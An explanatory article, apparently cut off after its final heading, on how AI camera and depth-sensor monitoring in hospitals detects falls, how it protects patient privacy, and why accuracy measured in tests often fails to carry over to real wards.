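# Failure modes of AI camera monitoring in hospitals

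## How camera monitoring works in a hospital

In ambient camera monitoring, fixed cameras or depth sensors continuously observe a hospital room and software interprets their output, with nothing attached to the patient. Hospitals use it to detect falls and attempts to leave the bed, to measure pulse and breathing, and in some cases to observe how staff work. Much of the interest is in falls, about a million of which happen in United States hospitals every year, according to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*. Hospitals have traditionally assigned a staff member to sit with the patients at highest risk, which is expensive. Harerimana and Mchunu (2026) also judge the evidence that these sitters prevent falls to be weak in *Watching without walls*, a review of 25 studies of remote and automated observation.

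### From the sensor to the bedside

Lee and colleagues studied a haematology and oncology ward in Chuncheon, South Korea, where the hospital introduced a camera system called AI-PAM in January 2022. A patient weak after treatment might wake at night in one of the ward's five-bed rooms and start to get up for the toilet without calling anyone.

In one setup, a ceiling-mounted colour camera with a fisheye lens covers more than 180 degrees, so little of the room is out of view. It sends video day and night to a central server on a separate network, which deletes recordings after one day. Other hospitals use depth cameras or lidar (light detection and ranging, which times the return of laser pulses) to capture the shape of a body without an ordinary picture, or colour cameras that switch to near-infrared when the room is dark.

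Software on the server selects single frames and converts each person in them into a two-dimensional skeleton, a set of points marking the joints. It determines posture from the joints' relative positions and from changes between frames. Because several people share the room, it also tracks each figure by the position of the bed, which keeps one patient's movements from being attributed to another.

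The system then applies an alert rule. AI-PAM sends an alert when it detects a patient lying on the floor, sitting on the floor, squatting or bending at the waist. The patient in this example may sit up, stand and walk upright to the door without triggering an alert. AI-PAM sends one if the patient bends down to feel for slippers, crouches as their legs give way, or is already on the floor. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule may do little to prevent falls. They contrast it with Verso Vision, a system in an Italian hospital that alerts nurses when a patient tries to leave the bed, leaves it or stays in the toilet for a long time. A bed-exit alert, which warns that a patient is leaving or about to leave the bed, comes earlier but relies on weaker evidence, such as a shift of the trunk that a restless sleeper might also make.

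The alert appears on a dashboard at the nurses' station, where the video window for that room automatically enlarges. In a performance test, the software took about a hundredth of a second to turn a detection into an alert, so almost all the remaining delay is the time a nurse takes to notice the screen, look at the blurred picture, decide to visit and walk to the bed. If the patient has reached the toilet by then, the camera no longer helps, because the system does not cover bathrooms or corridors.

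Answering an alert can mean leaving another patient. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional night nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She has just gone in to check on a patient when a virtual nurse, whose name and location she never learns, tells her to go to another patient who is at risk of falling. Because the night nurse is a composite, the scene doesn't show how often this happens.

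### Who watches and who receives the alert

Hospitals can use cameras and software to monitor patients or staff. They organise patient monitoring in three ways, and a result from one does not necessarily hold for another.

The simplest form of camera monitoring uses no detection software. A virtual sitter, also called a telesitter, watches several patients' video feeds from a central room and speaks to the patient or calls the nurse when something looks dangerous. In the studies that Harerimana and Mchunu reviewed, one sitter usually watched between 6 and 15 patients. UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, runs a large virtual sitter programme from a centre in metropolitan Denver. UCHealth's own account, *Centralized sitter model supports patient safety* (Allen, 2026), reports an average of 120 patients a day and more than 169,000 interventions in the 2026 fiscal year, or nearly four a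 day for each patient. A human observer can notice signs of trouble that no alert rule covers, which Lee and colleagues consider a possible advantage over current software. UCHealth also plans to introduce cameras with computer vision (UCHealth, *New AI upgrades in hospital rooms will enhance patient care and communication*), so its sitters may soon have software helping them.

Elsewhere software helps the sitter. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, cameras detect when a patient at risk of falling tries to leave the bed and notify a technician, who reminds the patient to stay there or calls a nurse on the floor, according to AONL, the American association of nurse leaders. The company LookDeep Health has run a system for virtual monitors in 11 hospitals, with its cameras on mobile carts. Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Patient Monitoring with AI*, all current or former employees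 of the company, set out its steps:

- A unit in the room takes one frame a second.
- A trained model draws boxes around people, beds and chairs, and labels each person as patient, staff or other.
- A calculation called optical flow estimates how far each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame, which gives a score for movement in the bed or the whole room.
- Fixed rules combine these results. If the software finds fewer than two people on average and at least one is a patient, it records that the patient is alone. A five-second filter smooths out errors in single frames.
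- The virtual monitor draws a "safety zone" on the picture, and the software tracks whether the patient crosses its edge.

Movement also matters in intensive care, where patients may be too ill to leave the bed. Gabriel and colleagues cite an earlier intensive care project that used video of patients' activity to detect sedation, delirium and agitation.

In some hospitals, as in Chuncheon, the software alerts nurses directly, without a sitter. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta uses lidar sensors from the company VirtuSense to detect movements that could lead to a fall. According to Emory Healthcare (2025), the system alerts staff up to 30 seconds beforehand, and an automated voice tells the patient to stay in bed until the care team arrives. *AI-based patient monitoring for fall prevention in stroke patients* (Danial, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of another such system in a Malaysian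 stroke unit. That system combines optical and thermal images and has a separate model for recognising staff.

English mental health wards use direct alerts for signals such as pulse and breathing. Infrared cameras in bedrooms measure both without waking the patient and can record clear or blurred clips of up to 15 seconds, according to *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, a guide for inspectors at the Care Quality Commission, the English regulator. One such system is Oxevision, which its maker, Oxehealth, renamed LIO in 2025.

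Software can also observe staff. Early research looked at hand washing. Albert Haque's Stanford dissertation, *Ambient intelligence for healthcare*, covers methods for detecting people and estimating their poses, and the use of these methods to monitor hand hygiene in hospitals. Researchers have also trained software to recognise surgical instruments, distinguish the phases of an operation and rate a surgeon's skill from the movement of the tools. *Deep learning-enabled medical computer vision* (Esteva, Chou and colleagues, 2021) explains that most of this surgical work used video from keyhole and robotic operations. It therefore did not depend on cameras that film the whole room.

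Hospitals are starting to install equipment that monitors whole rooms. UChicago Medicine is installing more than 1,800 devices across operating rooms, patient rooms and recovery units, with computer vision, voice recognition and location tracking, according to the American Hospital Association's *UChicago Medicine to Implement Smart Hospital Platform* (2026). Such cameras can follow the progress of an operation without assessing anyone, but a hospital could also use their output to judge its staff.

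### How to read the figures

Studies of these systems report a few standard measures. The table shows them for an invented ward of 30 beds, all full for 30 days. Patients left their beds without help 100 times and made 1,000 other movements, such as turning over or reaching for a glass, that software might mistake for a bed exit. The software sent 145 alerts, 95 for real exits and 50 for other movements. Three patients fell.

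| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real events that the system detects | 95 of 100 exits | 95% |
| Specificity | Share of non-events that the system correctly leaves without an alert | 950 of 1,000 other movements | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that correspond to a real event | 95 of 145 alerts | 66% |
| Falls per 1,000 patient-days | Falls divided by the total days patients spent on the ward, times 1,000 | 3 ÷ 900 × 1,000 | 3.3 |

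A third of the alerts are false even though sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, because ordinary movements outnumber exits ten to one. Manufacturers do not always report all these numbers from their tests. AI-PAM detected 99.7% of falls in a test on images of falls, but the results did not include specificity, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the system would send nurses false alerts.

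A ward's fall rate depends heavily on which patients it admits. Harerimana and Mchunu report that hospitals usually have 3 to 5 falls per 1,000 patient-days, while psychogeriatric units, which care for older people with mental illness or dementia, have 17 to 67. The Chuncheon ward, which generally did not admit people with substantial cognitive impairment or limited mobility, had about one fall per 1,000 patient-days. A difference between two hospitals' fall rates is therefore weak evidence of how well their cameras work.

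One way to test whether a camera system changes the rate of falls is a before-and-after study, which compares outcomes on the same wards before and after installation. Such a study can show that falls became rarer, but not whether the cameras, a change in staffing or greater attention to falls caused the decrease.

A matched cohort study pairs each monitored patient with an unmonitored one who is similar in recorded characteristics such as age, sex and number of illnesses. Any difference that the researchers did not match or adjust for can still distort the result.

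A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole wards or hospitals to either the new system or usual care. With enough wards, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a difference in fall rates too large to be explained by chance is good evidence that the system caused it.

These designs can overlap. Lee and colleagues matched 3,002 admissions from 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 3,002 from 2023 and 2024, so their matched cohort is also a before-and-after comparison. Emory's evaluation began with one pilot unit, where falls declined. Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) points out that the evaluation's design leaves open how much of the change came from the sensor and how much from nurses reorganising their work around it. Most of the literature has the same weakness. Only two of the 25 studies in Harerimana and Mchunu's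 review had a comparison group over the same period.

### From research to routine use

*Illuminating the dark spaces of healthcare with ambient intelligence* (Haque, Milstein and Fei-Fei, 2020), a review in *Nature*, covers the use in health care of ambient intelligence, meaning rooms that sense people's presence and respond to it. The survey *Deep Learning applications for COVID-19* summarises the review as arguing that software already helped doctors choose diagnoses and treatments, but that the physical side of care, such as whether someone had washed their hands, had received far less attention. Arnold Milstein told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the purpose was to reduce fatal errors that arise from the number of patients and the complexity of their care. He and his co-authors expected early hospital uses in intensive care units and operating rooms. Later in 2020,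 all three also contributed to *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings*, by Martinez-Martin, Luo and colleagues.

Hospitals were already using camera monitoring before the review. According to the Care Quality Commission, contactless monitoring was in widespread use in English mental health wards by 2018. In the United States, much of the recent growth has been in ordinary patient rooms. AdventHealth, a hospital system based in Florida, aims to equip 13,000 rooms in 57 hospitals with digital whiteboards, door signs and computer-vision cameras by the end of 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *Why Health Systems Are Increasingly Investing in Smart Rooms* (2026). *AdventHealth designs smart rooms for hospitals* (Southwick, 2026) reported that about half of the system's patient rooms were ready in July.

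AdventHealth's 13,000 rooms show how quickly hospitals are installing cameras, but only some of those cameras may ever be used to watch for danger. AdventHealth describes the video link as a way to hold remote consultations, admit and discharge patients, and bring in relatives or interpreters, and does not mention fall alerts.

Emory's figures are smaller and cover only fall alerts. In March 2025 it had equipped 32 rooms and planned to reach 1,000 beds that year. By November 2026 it had extended the system from the pilot unit to five more hospitals. Companies are also combining bedside monitoring with other hospital software. In November 2026, LeanTaaS, which sells tools for managing beds and operating rooms, bought LookDeep Health (Pennic, 2026, *LeanTaaS Acquires LookDeep Health to Connect In-Room Vision AI with Hospital Operations*).

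Published evaluations of the software are few by comparison. Harerimana and Mchunu searched for studies up to July 2026 and found 25, of which 17 relied entirely on human observers for detection and seven used AI.

### What has to go right

Camera monitoring can prevent a fall only if someone arrives in time to stop it, which depends on four conditions. The image must still show the patient's posture after the hospital has blurred or simplified it for privacy. The software must recognise that posture on a real ward, where the light may be poor, a blanket may cover the patient or a visitor may block the view. The alert must reach a nurse who has not learned to ignore such alerts. It must also come early enough for the nurse to cross the ward. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

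Staff must also keep visiting patients in person, because a camera with an alert rule detects only what the rule describes. They must keep working safely after they get used to being on camera. Even then, fewer falls in monitored beds are an improvement only if the harm does not shift to bathrooms, corridors or patients without cameras. Patients need to know how they are being monitored and what say they have in it, and someone in the hospital needs the authority to switch the system off if it does not work.

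## Methods for protecting privacy in the images

A camera that can show a patient falling can also show the patient undressing or using a bedpan. Hospitals limit what it reveals by choosing a sensor that captures less detail, by removing detail from the picture, or by controlling who can see the picture and how long it is stored. Some of the lost detail would have helped the software or the nurse monitor the patient.

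### Sensors that capture less

Depth cameras and lidar measure the distance to each point in the room and ignore colour. The resulting picture has no skin tone, no readable text and little facial detail, but it still shows the patient's height, build, posture and way of moving. These sensors usually supply their own infrared light, so they also work at night.

Depth cameras can evidently detect bed exits well enough without colour. The American company Ocuvera chose them partly to hide patients' identities, according to Brown Kramer, Sabalka and colleagues in *Automated Depth Video Monitoring For Fall Reduction*. Across 15 hospitals, its software detected 97.4% of the occasions when a patient left the bed unattended. The researchers did not test a colour camera alongside it, so the effect of giving up colour remains unmeasured. A depth image would not show blood on the floor or a change in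 the colour of a patient's lips.

A thermal camera records the heat that people and objects give off. Writing and most facial features disappear, while a warm body stands out against cooler bedding, even in the dark. But a thick blanket can hide the position of the limbs, and a mattress stays warm for a while after the patient leaves. The system in the Malaysian stroke unit combined thermal and optical images. Combining the two gives the software more information, but privacy still depends on how the system handles the optical images.

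Lowering the resolution also removes detail. A head that covers 40 by 40 pixels in a 640-by-480 picture covers only 2 by 2 when the picture is reduced to 32 by 24. Nobody could recognise the face, though software might still distinguish a person lying on the floor from one standing. A hand on the bed rail or a foot over the edge of the mattress would shrink to a pixel or less. Low resolution is therefore likely to harm early warning of a bed exit more than detection of a fall that has already happened.

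### Blurring and skeletons

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. If the system blurs the picture before the detection software receives it, the software loses the same detail as a human viewer. Blurring only the version on the nurses' screen does not impair detection, but it leaves a clear picture somewhere in the system that other people may be able to reach.

Oxevision's software analyses clear video and shows staff a blurred version after an alert, according to documents that North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust, an English mental health provider, released in *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2025). AI-PAM, the system in Chuncheon, computes skeletons from colour images and shows nurses a blurred feed. Lee and colleagues do not report whether the software analyses the images before or after they are blurred, and they do not compare its detection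 with and without blurring.

A skeleton with 17 joints in two dimensions consists of 34 numbers per frame. These numbers leave out the face, clothing and room, but also much of the context, such as whether a patient sitting on the edge of the bed is holding the rail or has a drip line around one foot. A system such as AI-PAM still needs an ordinary picture to find the joints. If a blanket hides the patient's legs, the software must estimate their position or omit them.

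### Processing, storage and networks

A computer beside the camera can analyse the picture and send out only alerts, so someone who broke into the central server would find alerts but no video. But nurses often want to see the room before they walk to it. Ocuvera attaches a computer to each camera but also sends depth video to a mobile app. Nurses told the company that false alerts mattered less because they could quickly check the picture.

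AI-PAM's separate network makes attacks over the internet harder, but it does not stop staff with a login from misusing the images.

Deleting AI-PAM's recordings after one day limits how much an intruder could copy or a manager could search, but it also removes evidence. If a patient complains on Monday about rough handling the previous Friday, the video will already have been deleted.

Companies also lose material for correcting their software. Oxehealth kept some clear video to reduce false alerts, avoid suppressing real ones and check that updates did not make detection worse, according to a 2019 assessment for Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (EPUT), a mental health provider in the east of England. The assessment appears in EPUT's *Freedom of Information Request*.

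### AI-PAM and Oxevision on the ward

The two systems give staff different views of the room.

| | AI-PAM in Chuncheon | Oxevision in English mental health wards |
|---|---|---|
| View without an alert | Continuous blurred video of eight rooms | Room status, such as "in bed" |
| View after an alert | Enlarged blurred video | Blurred video for up to 15 seconds |
| Clear view for ward staff | None reported | Up to 15 seconds when measuring pulse and breathing |
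| Sound | Off | Off |
| Storage | One day | Usually 24 hours for clear video, up to two years for blurred video |

AI-PAM's blur is light enough for nurses to recognise what is happening. When staff close the curtains for a procedure, a "privacy mode" blurs the picture further. The patient is usually safe then because a nurse or doctor is at the bedside. But if the staff leave and the curtain stays closed, anyone checking the dashboard has the least detailed picture of a patient who may be alone. If the extra blur covers the whole picture, it also hides up to four other patients in the room. Lee and colleagues give no detection results for privacy mode. Turning off the sound protects conversations about diagnosis and treatment, but it also stops the system from picking up a call for help.

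Oxevision shows staff a clear picture when they take a routine measurement and a blurred one when it alerts them to a possible emergency. Its certification as a medical device requires the clear view so that staff can confirm that they are measuring the patient's pulse and breathing correctly. After an alert, the blur protects the privacy of a patient who may be undressed, but it also makes the alert harder to verify. For example, if a patient has stayed close to the door for a long time, staff may not be able to tell from a blurred figure whether the patient is waiting to go out or harming themselves.

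The 15-second limit applies to each view. According to Oxford Health's *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*, a patient information page reviewed in April 2025, managers forbid staff to open the view more than twice in succession, so a member of staff can watch for about 30 seconds. If they still cannot confirm that the patient is safe, they must go to the room.

North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust has a stricter rule for alerts. Staff may look at the blurred picture first, but they must also check the patient in person. This removes the danger of misreading the blur, though it also means staff must go to the patient even when the alert is false.

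The gap in monitoring is larger in bathrooms. In the trust's seclusion rooms, where staff isolate a patient from the rest of the ward, Oxevision warns staff when the patient enters the bathroom but raises no activity alerts while the patient is there. Hospitals have good reason to keep cameras out of bathrooms, but patients fall there too. Brown Kramer and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of hospital falls happened in the bathroom after the patient had left a bed or chair.

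Storage is more complicated than the 24-hour limit suggests. Oxehealth described it in October 2021, in an assessment included in North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2024):

- A server at the hospital holds clear, encrypted video for at least 24 hours and sometimes about 72 hours, then records over it.
- The system sends blurred video over the internet to Amazon servers in the UK, where Oxehealth can keep it for up to two years.
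- Within three months of installation, Oxehealth may save clear video of patients for testing. The limit is an average of 60 minutes per room and 120 minutes for any one room. The company may keep these clips for up to two years and then replace them with new ones.
- Oxehealth may also save clear clips to investigate a fault, or at the hospital's request after an incident. Its staff or a courier carry clear video of patients on encrypted storage devices.

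By May 2024 the conditions were tighter in at least one respect. According to a later version of the assessment, engineers examine clear video only after the trust asks or instructs them to. Patients who hear that the system deletes clear video after 24 hours still need to know about the exceptions.

The trust promises in its procedures that monitoring will never affect patients' privacy because staff cannot see live "salient data", Oxehealth's term for clear video. The same procedures contradict this by giving staff a clear live view whenever they measure pulse and breathing.

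### Recognising people without their faces

Oxehealth and the hospitals that use its system often describe blurred video as anonymous. Researchers have tested similar claims about skeletons and depth images by trying to re-identify the people recorded. They train software on recordings of known people, then measure how often its top match for a new recording is the correct person.

A skeleton, which records only the positions of a person's joints, can still reveal who the person is. Limb lengths, body proportions, and the timing and style of movement differ between people. In *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026), software used skeletons to identify the right person in 75.4% of clips from a public collection of movements by 40 people. Random guessing would be right in 2.5% of clips.

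Carr and colleagues then tried to hide these differences. Their program shifts the joints slightly in each frame, taking earlier frames into account. They trained it to confuse software that identifies people while leaving the action recognisable. The result depended on how much the attacker knew:

| Test | Before alteration | After alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by software trained on ordinary skeletons | 75.4% | 10.4% |
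| Identification by the same type of software retrained on altered skeletons | Not applicable | 43.4% |
| Identification by the strongest attacker | Not applicable | 49.3% |
| Recognition of actions by existing software | 89.1% | 37.0% |
| Recognition of actions by retrained software | Not applicable | 83.9% |

An attacker who obtained the program that alters the skeletons and trained on its output would still identify the person in about half the clips, nearly 20 times the rate of random guessing. A company that tested the method only against existing identification software would miss this and conclude that it worked well. A hospital that fed the altered skeletons into its current software would lose most of its ability to recognise actions, but retraining the software would limit the loss to about five percentage points. The tests used general actions rather than falls on a ward, so the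 loss for a fall detector could be larger or smaller.

Changing into a hospital gown may not prevent a patient from being recognised. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics* (2025) presents a method that recognises people by how their skeletons move, even when they wear different clothes. The paper also describes using skeletons alone as a way to satisfy privacy concerns.

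Depth images have a similar weakness, because software can use them to match recordings of the same person. Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas (2026) tested this in *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization*, using recordings of people entering and leaving an area. In a collection of 1,027 people filmed from the ceiling, the software's first guess was right in 88.4% of tests with depth alone and 99.5% with colour added. On two smaller collections, its first guess with depth alone was right in 78.6% and 60.7% of tests.

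The software was less accurate in new settings. When the researchers trained it on the largest collection and tested it on the other two, its accuracy fell to 47.8% and 25.0%. An outsider without recordings from a particular ward would therefore have a harder task than the hospital or its supplier.

With depth alone, accuracy was close to 100% in small groups and fell to about 86% in larger ones. A ward of 30 patients is a small group. Matching everyone at once also worked better than matching each person separately, because the software could rule out people it had already paired. Knowing which patients are on a ward could give an attacker the same advantage.

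Delécluse and colleagues have since run a competition on this problem, described in *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification* (2026). They recorded 86 people walking a short path under four overhead cameras and kept some of the recordings for the final test. With depth images alone, the best team's first guess was right 98.9% of the time. The median result was 30.6%, so the task was difficult, but an attacker needs only one program that works well.

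The competition also asked teams to start with a colour recording and find the same person among depth recordings. The best team succeeded in 99.8% of tests, although the median success rate was 8.8%. If the best team's method worked equally well in a hospital, someone with ordinary video from a corridor camera could use it to find a patient in the depth recordings from a bedroom. Delécluse and colleagues conclude that depth recordings improve privacy but do not guarantee it.

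None of these studies tested patients in hospital beds. A person lying under a blanket reveals less of their shape than someone walking, and nothing of their gait. But cameras in patients' rooms also record them when they get up and walk, which is when fall monitoring matters most.

### A bed number and a time

The room and time in a system's records are usually enough to identify a patient, without gait analysis. If a system records that the patient in room 7 left the bed at 02:14 on 3 March, anyone with the ward's bed list for that night can find the patient's name. Blurring the picture, replacing it with a skeleton or depth image, or storing no picture at all does not prevent this.

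The hospital must keep the room number because the nurse needs it to find the patient. In its May 2024 assessment, EPUT answered "no" when asked whether it could use anonymous data for its purposes. Oxevision labels data by room, but an additional module, which replaces paper records of routine checks, connects the system to patients' names, dates of birth and NHS numbers. EPUT says that these details stay encrypted as they pass through Oxehealth's system and that the company's staff cannot see them.

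Oxehealth describes its blurred images as "irreversibly blurred" and unable to identify a person, but the room and time may still identify the patient even if nobody can reverse the blur. The company's more careful 2021 assessment treats blurred video as non-personal only when Oxehealth does not have clear video of the same events, a condition that fails whenever it saves a clear clip. The hospital always has the bed list, so it can tell which patient a blurred video shows, even though this may be hard for an outsider.

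### When access controls fail

In March 2021, a hacker gained access to more than 150,000 live cameras belonging to customers of Verkada, a Californian company that sells internet-connected security cameras. The hacker could watch patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The hacker could also access audio recordings and customers' addresses and Wi-Fi credentials.

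These were general security cameras, not fall-detection systems, but a hospital that connects patient cameras to a supplier's servers faces the same danger. The FTC alleged that Verkada had failed to require unique and complex passwords, encrypt customers' data adequately or secure its networks. It also alleged that the company had no central system for logging activity and raising alerts, and did not regularly test its networks for weaknesses, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Penalizes Cloud-Based Physical Security Company for Data Security and CAN-SPAM Violations* (2024).

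Keeping recordings only briefly would not have stopped the hacker from watching live video. Blurring the video only on the nurses' screen would not have helped either if the hacker could reach the camera's original feed. Depth sensors would have exposed less, and cameras that analysed the picture in the room and sent out only alerts would have left no video to intercept on the network.

A supplier's own description of its security is weak evidence. Verkada's 2018 privacy policy promised "best-in-class" security tools. Oxehealth reports that outside experts try to break into its system at least twice a year and that an accredited body audits its security management. Such checks give a hospital stronger evidence, though they cannot rule out a breach.

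The FTC announced a proposed settlement with Verkada on 30 August 2024, according to the law firm Hunton. The order would require the company to set up a security programme with independent audits. Its $2.95 million penalty was for unwanted marketing emails, not for exposing patients.

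## How accurate detection is on real wards

Detection software processes video frames in several steps to identify events, such as a patient leaving the bed. An error at any step can cause a false alert or a missed fall. Published accuracy scores often cover only one or two of these steps.

### From frames to an event

The software first locates people and furniture, usually by drawing a box around each. It can miss a patient under a blanket or mistake a heap of bedding for a person. Models trained on everyday photographs do this badly in hospitals. Gabriel and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf model scored 0.41 for finding people in patients' rooms, while the same type of model scored 0.91 after training on hospital images. These are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) into one number between 0 and 1:

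F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV ÷ (sensitivity + PPV)

The score is low if either measure is low. It takes no account of how many non-events the software correctly leaves alone.

The software must then tell the patient from staff and visitors. It may report a fall if it mistakes a crouching nurse for the patient, or ignore a real fall if it mistakes a patient in street clothes for a visitor. The review *Potentials and Challenges of Pervasive Sensing in the Intensive Care Unit* describes depth-camera systems that recognised patients moving in and out of bed without first identifying which person was the patient.

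The software next determines posture, either by estimating the positions of the joints or by classifying the whole picture as, say, lying or sitting. A ceiling camera captures mostly the head and shoulders of someone standing below it, which makes standing harder to tell from squatting. Blankets and bed rails hide joints, so the software has to infer their positions.

Tracking links each figure to the same person in later frames, but it can swap the identities of two people who pass close together. AI-PAM, the system in Chuncheon, uses the position of the bed to tell patients apart, which presumably works less well once they are walking around. LookDeep's system analyses one frame a second, so a quick fall may appear in only one or two frames. Its five-second filter, which removes errors, can also remove brief events.

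Finally, the software applies a rule, which can give the wrong answer even if every earlier step was correct. A patient bending down for a slipper meets AI-PAM's alert rule without being in danger. LookDeep's software records a patient as alone if it counts fewer than two people in the room, so a patient will appear to be alone if a curtain hides the nurse. In a five-bed room the count would rarely fall below two, so the software would almost never record anyone as alone.

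### Why laboratory scores do not carry over

Most fall detectors learn from videos of healthy volunteers falling on purpose. Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) combined eight collections of such videos, covering 101 people and 29 camera views, with 818 videos of genuine accidents in *OmniFall*. They trained the same type of model on individual collections, then tested each version on unseen videos from its own collection and on the accidents. The table gives F1 scores for three of the collections. "Fallen" means the person is already on the ground.

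| Training videos | Falls, same collection | Falls, real accidents | Fallen, same collection | Fallen, real accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le2i | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| CMDFall | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| UP-Fall | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

For CMDFall, the largest of the eight collections, sensitivity to falls dropped from 91% to 51% and specificity from 99% to 87%. The scores are worse for people already on the ground, although the patients who stay down are the ones who most need help on a ward. This is probably because volunteers get up straight away, so the model is trained on few examples of someone who stays down.

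More varied training helped. A model trained on all eight collections scored 0.61 for falls and 0.39 for people on the ground. After further training on computer-generated videos and some of the real accidents, it scored 0.76 and 0.54. The accident videos show people of all kinds, often outdoors, and Schneider and colleagues chose clips in which the fall was clearly visible. The results therefore show how much scores can drop when the setting changes, but they aren't an estimate of accuracy on a ward.

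Falls in hospital can look different from the falls that volunteers stage for video. A patient who slides slowly off a chair makes few of the movements that a volunteer makes when toppling onto a mat. Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring*, a follow-up from LookDeep, describe 32 falls that clinical observers reviewed. Six of the seven falls directly from a chair involved a badly positioned footrest or patient. Six of the twelve falls directly from a bed happened during a failed transfer.

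Real falls are also rare and take much longer to collect than acted ones, which limits both training and testing. The follow-up used data from thousands of monitoring units over 17 months but matched only 43 confirmed falls to the software's records.

Cameras can also miss falls when something in the room blocks their view. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) recorded staged falls in a bedroom with a thermal camera. All 17 falls staged while the camera stood low behind the bed ended out of its view. Curtains, equipment and staff at the bedside can block a hospital camera in the same way, and better software cannot recover what the camera did not record.

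They also tested two conventional detectors that they had built using volunteers' falls in a laboratory. In clips of new volunteers, one detected every fall and the other 94%, and each wrongly flagged about 1% of the clips without falls. In the bedroom, the same detectors raised 14 and 24 false alarms a day. A shared hospital room has more people and movement than a bedroom at home.

### How the choice of test pictures inflates a score

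A score can also be too high because the test pictures closely resemble the training pictures. Suppose a camera takes one frame a second for an hour, and researchers randomly assign 80% of the 3,600 frames to training and 20% to testing. About 96% of the test frames will then have been taken within a second of a training frame. The software can score well by recognising the same patient, blanket and room, without having learned much about posture.

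*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) calls this "subject leakage" because the same people appear in both sets. It cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found some form of data leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines.

The size of the effect varies. In *Deep Learning Supplants Visual Analysis by Experienced Operators*, a study of heart scans, mixing each patient's images between the training and test sets raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points. *More slices, less truth*, which also covers medical scans, reports that studies with randomly chosen test images usually exceed 95% accuracy, while those that test on different patients reach 60% to 90%. But in *A View Independent Classification Framework for Yoga Postures* (2022), the F1 score fell only from 0.997 to 0.980 when the researchers tested on people who were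 not in the training set. Yoga poses are distinct and people hold them deliberately, which may explain the small drop. Poses are harder to classify in hospital patients half hidden by bedding.

Testing on new patients removes this leak, but the rooms, beds and camera positions may still be the same as in the training data. The CMDFall model scored 0.93 on volunteers who were not in its training data, but its score fell to 0.52 when the setting changed. A hospital buying a system needs results from hospitals that supplied no training data.

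### An early test in intensive care

*A computer vision system for deep learning-based detection of patient mobilization activities* (Yeung, Rinaldo and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test on real patients. The software was meant to measure how often intensive care patients got moving, which helps recovery, rather than to send alerts. Depth sensors recorded seven rooms at a hospital in Salt Lake City for two months. Nurses flagged roughly when patients got into or out of a bed or chair, and research assistants marked the exact frames of these 563 events.

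The software recognised the four movements with an average sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 89.2%, measured frame by frame. Both figures include a gain of four to five points from adding 318 acted events to the training data. Acted material can therefore help when researchers combine it with real recordings and test only on real patients.

Counting the staff who helped was harder. The software gave the right number in 68.8% of cases on average. Most errors confused two helpers with three, probably because staff blocked the sensor's view of one another. When a patient moved without help, the software wrongly reported at least one helper 25% of the time. An alert system that made this error would not alert staff when a patient was getting up alone.

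Yeung and colleagues assigned events to training and testing at random, so both sets came from the same seven rooms and could include the same patients. The labelled video totalled only 5.7 hours, selected around known events from thousands of hours of recording. The specificity is therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform during the long periods when a patient sleeps, eats or receives visitors. The researchers acknowledged that they had no evidence from a substantially different environment, and expected data from more institutions to solve the problem.

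Two of them, Fei-Fei Li and Arnold Milstein, later co-wrote the 2020 *Nature* review that made the case for ambient intelligence in hospitals. Other groups trained software to recognise whether intensive care patients were lying in bed, sitting on the bed, sitting in a chair or standing. LookDeep later collected images from many more rooms, in 11 hospitals.

### What the AI-PAM bench test shows

The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, reported a 99.7% detection rate for images of falls in its performance test of AI-PAM. The results did not include sensitivity, specificity or overall accuracy, and Lee and colleagues note that the figure is not directly comparable with those from other studies.

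The detection rate resembles a sensitivity, but it counts images rather than patients' falls. A buyer can infer that the software recognises nearly all pictures like those in the test. If those pictures were clear views of people lying on an open floor, the buyer can infer little about how well it would recognise a patient wedged between a bed and a wall. Lee and colleagues do not say how many images there were, who was in them or where the testers took them. The title of the test report they cite refers to residents of long-term care facilities, so the images may not have come from a hospital.

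Software that labelled every picture a fall would have 100% sensitivity. The missing specificity figure matters because the system runs all day. If it checked each of the 38 beds in the monitored rooms once a second, it would make about 3.3 million checks a day. Even with a specificity of 99.99%, it would make more than 300 false detections a day, although some would belong to the same incident.

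The ward's own records could provide better evidence, but it would accumulate slowly. Lee and colleagues counted 17 falls in the matched group after installation and do not report how many of them the software detected. Even if it had detected all 17, that would be too few falls to rule out a true sensitivity as low as 80%. A buyer who wants a firm figure needs pooled results from many wards, with every fall counted whether or not the system sent an alert.

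### What LookDeep tested

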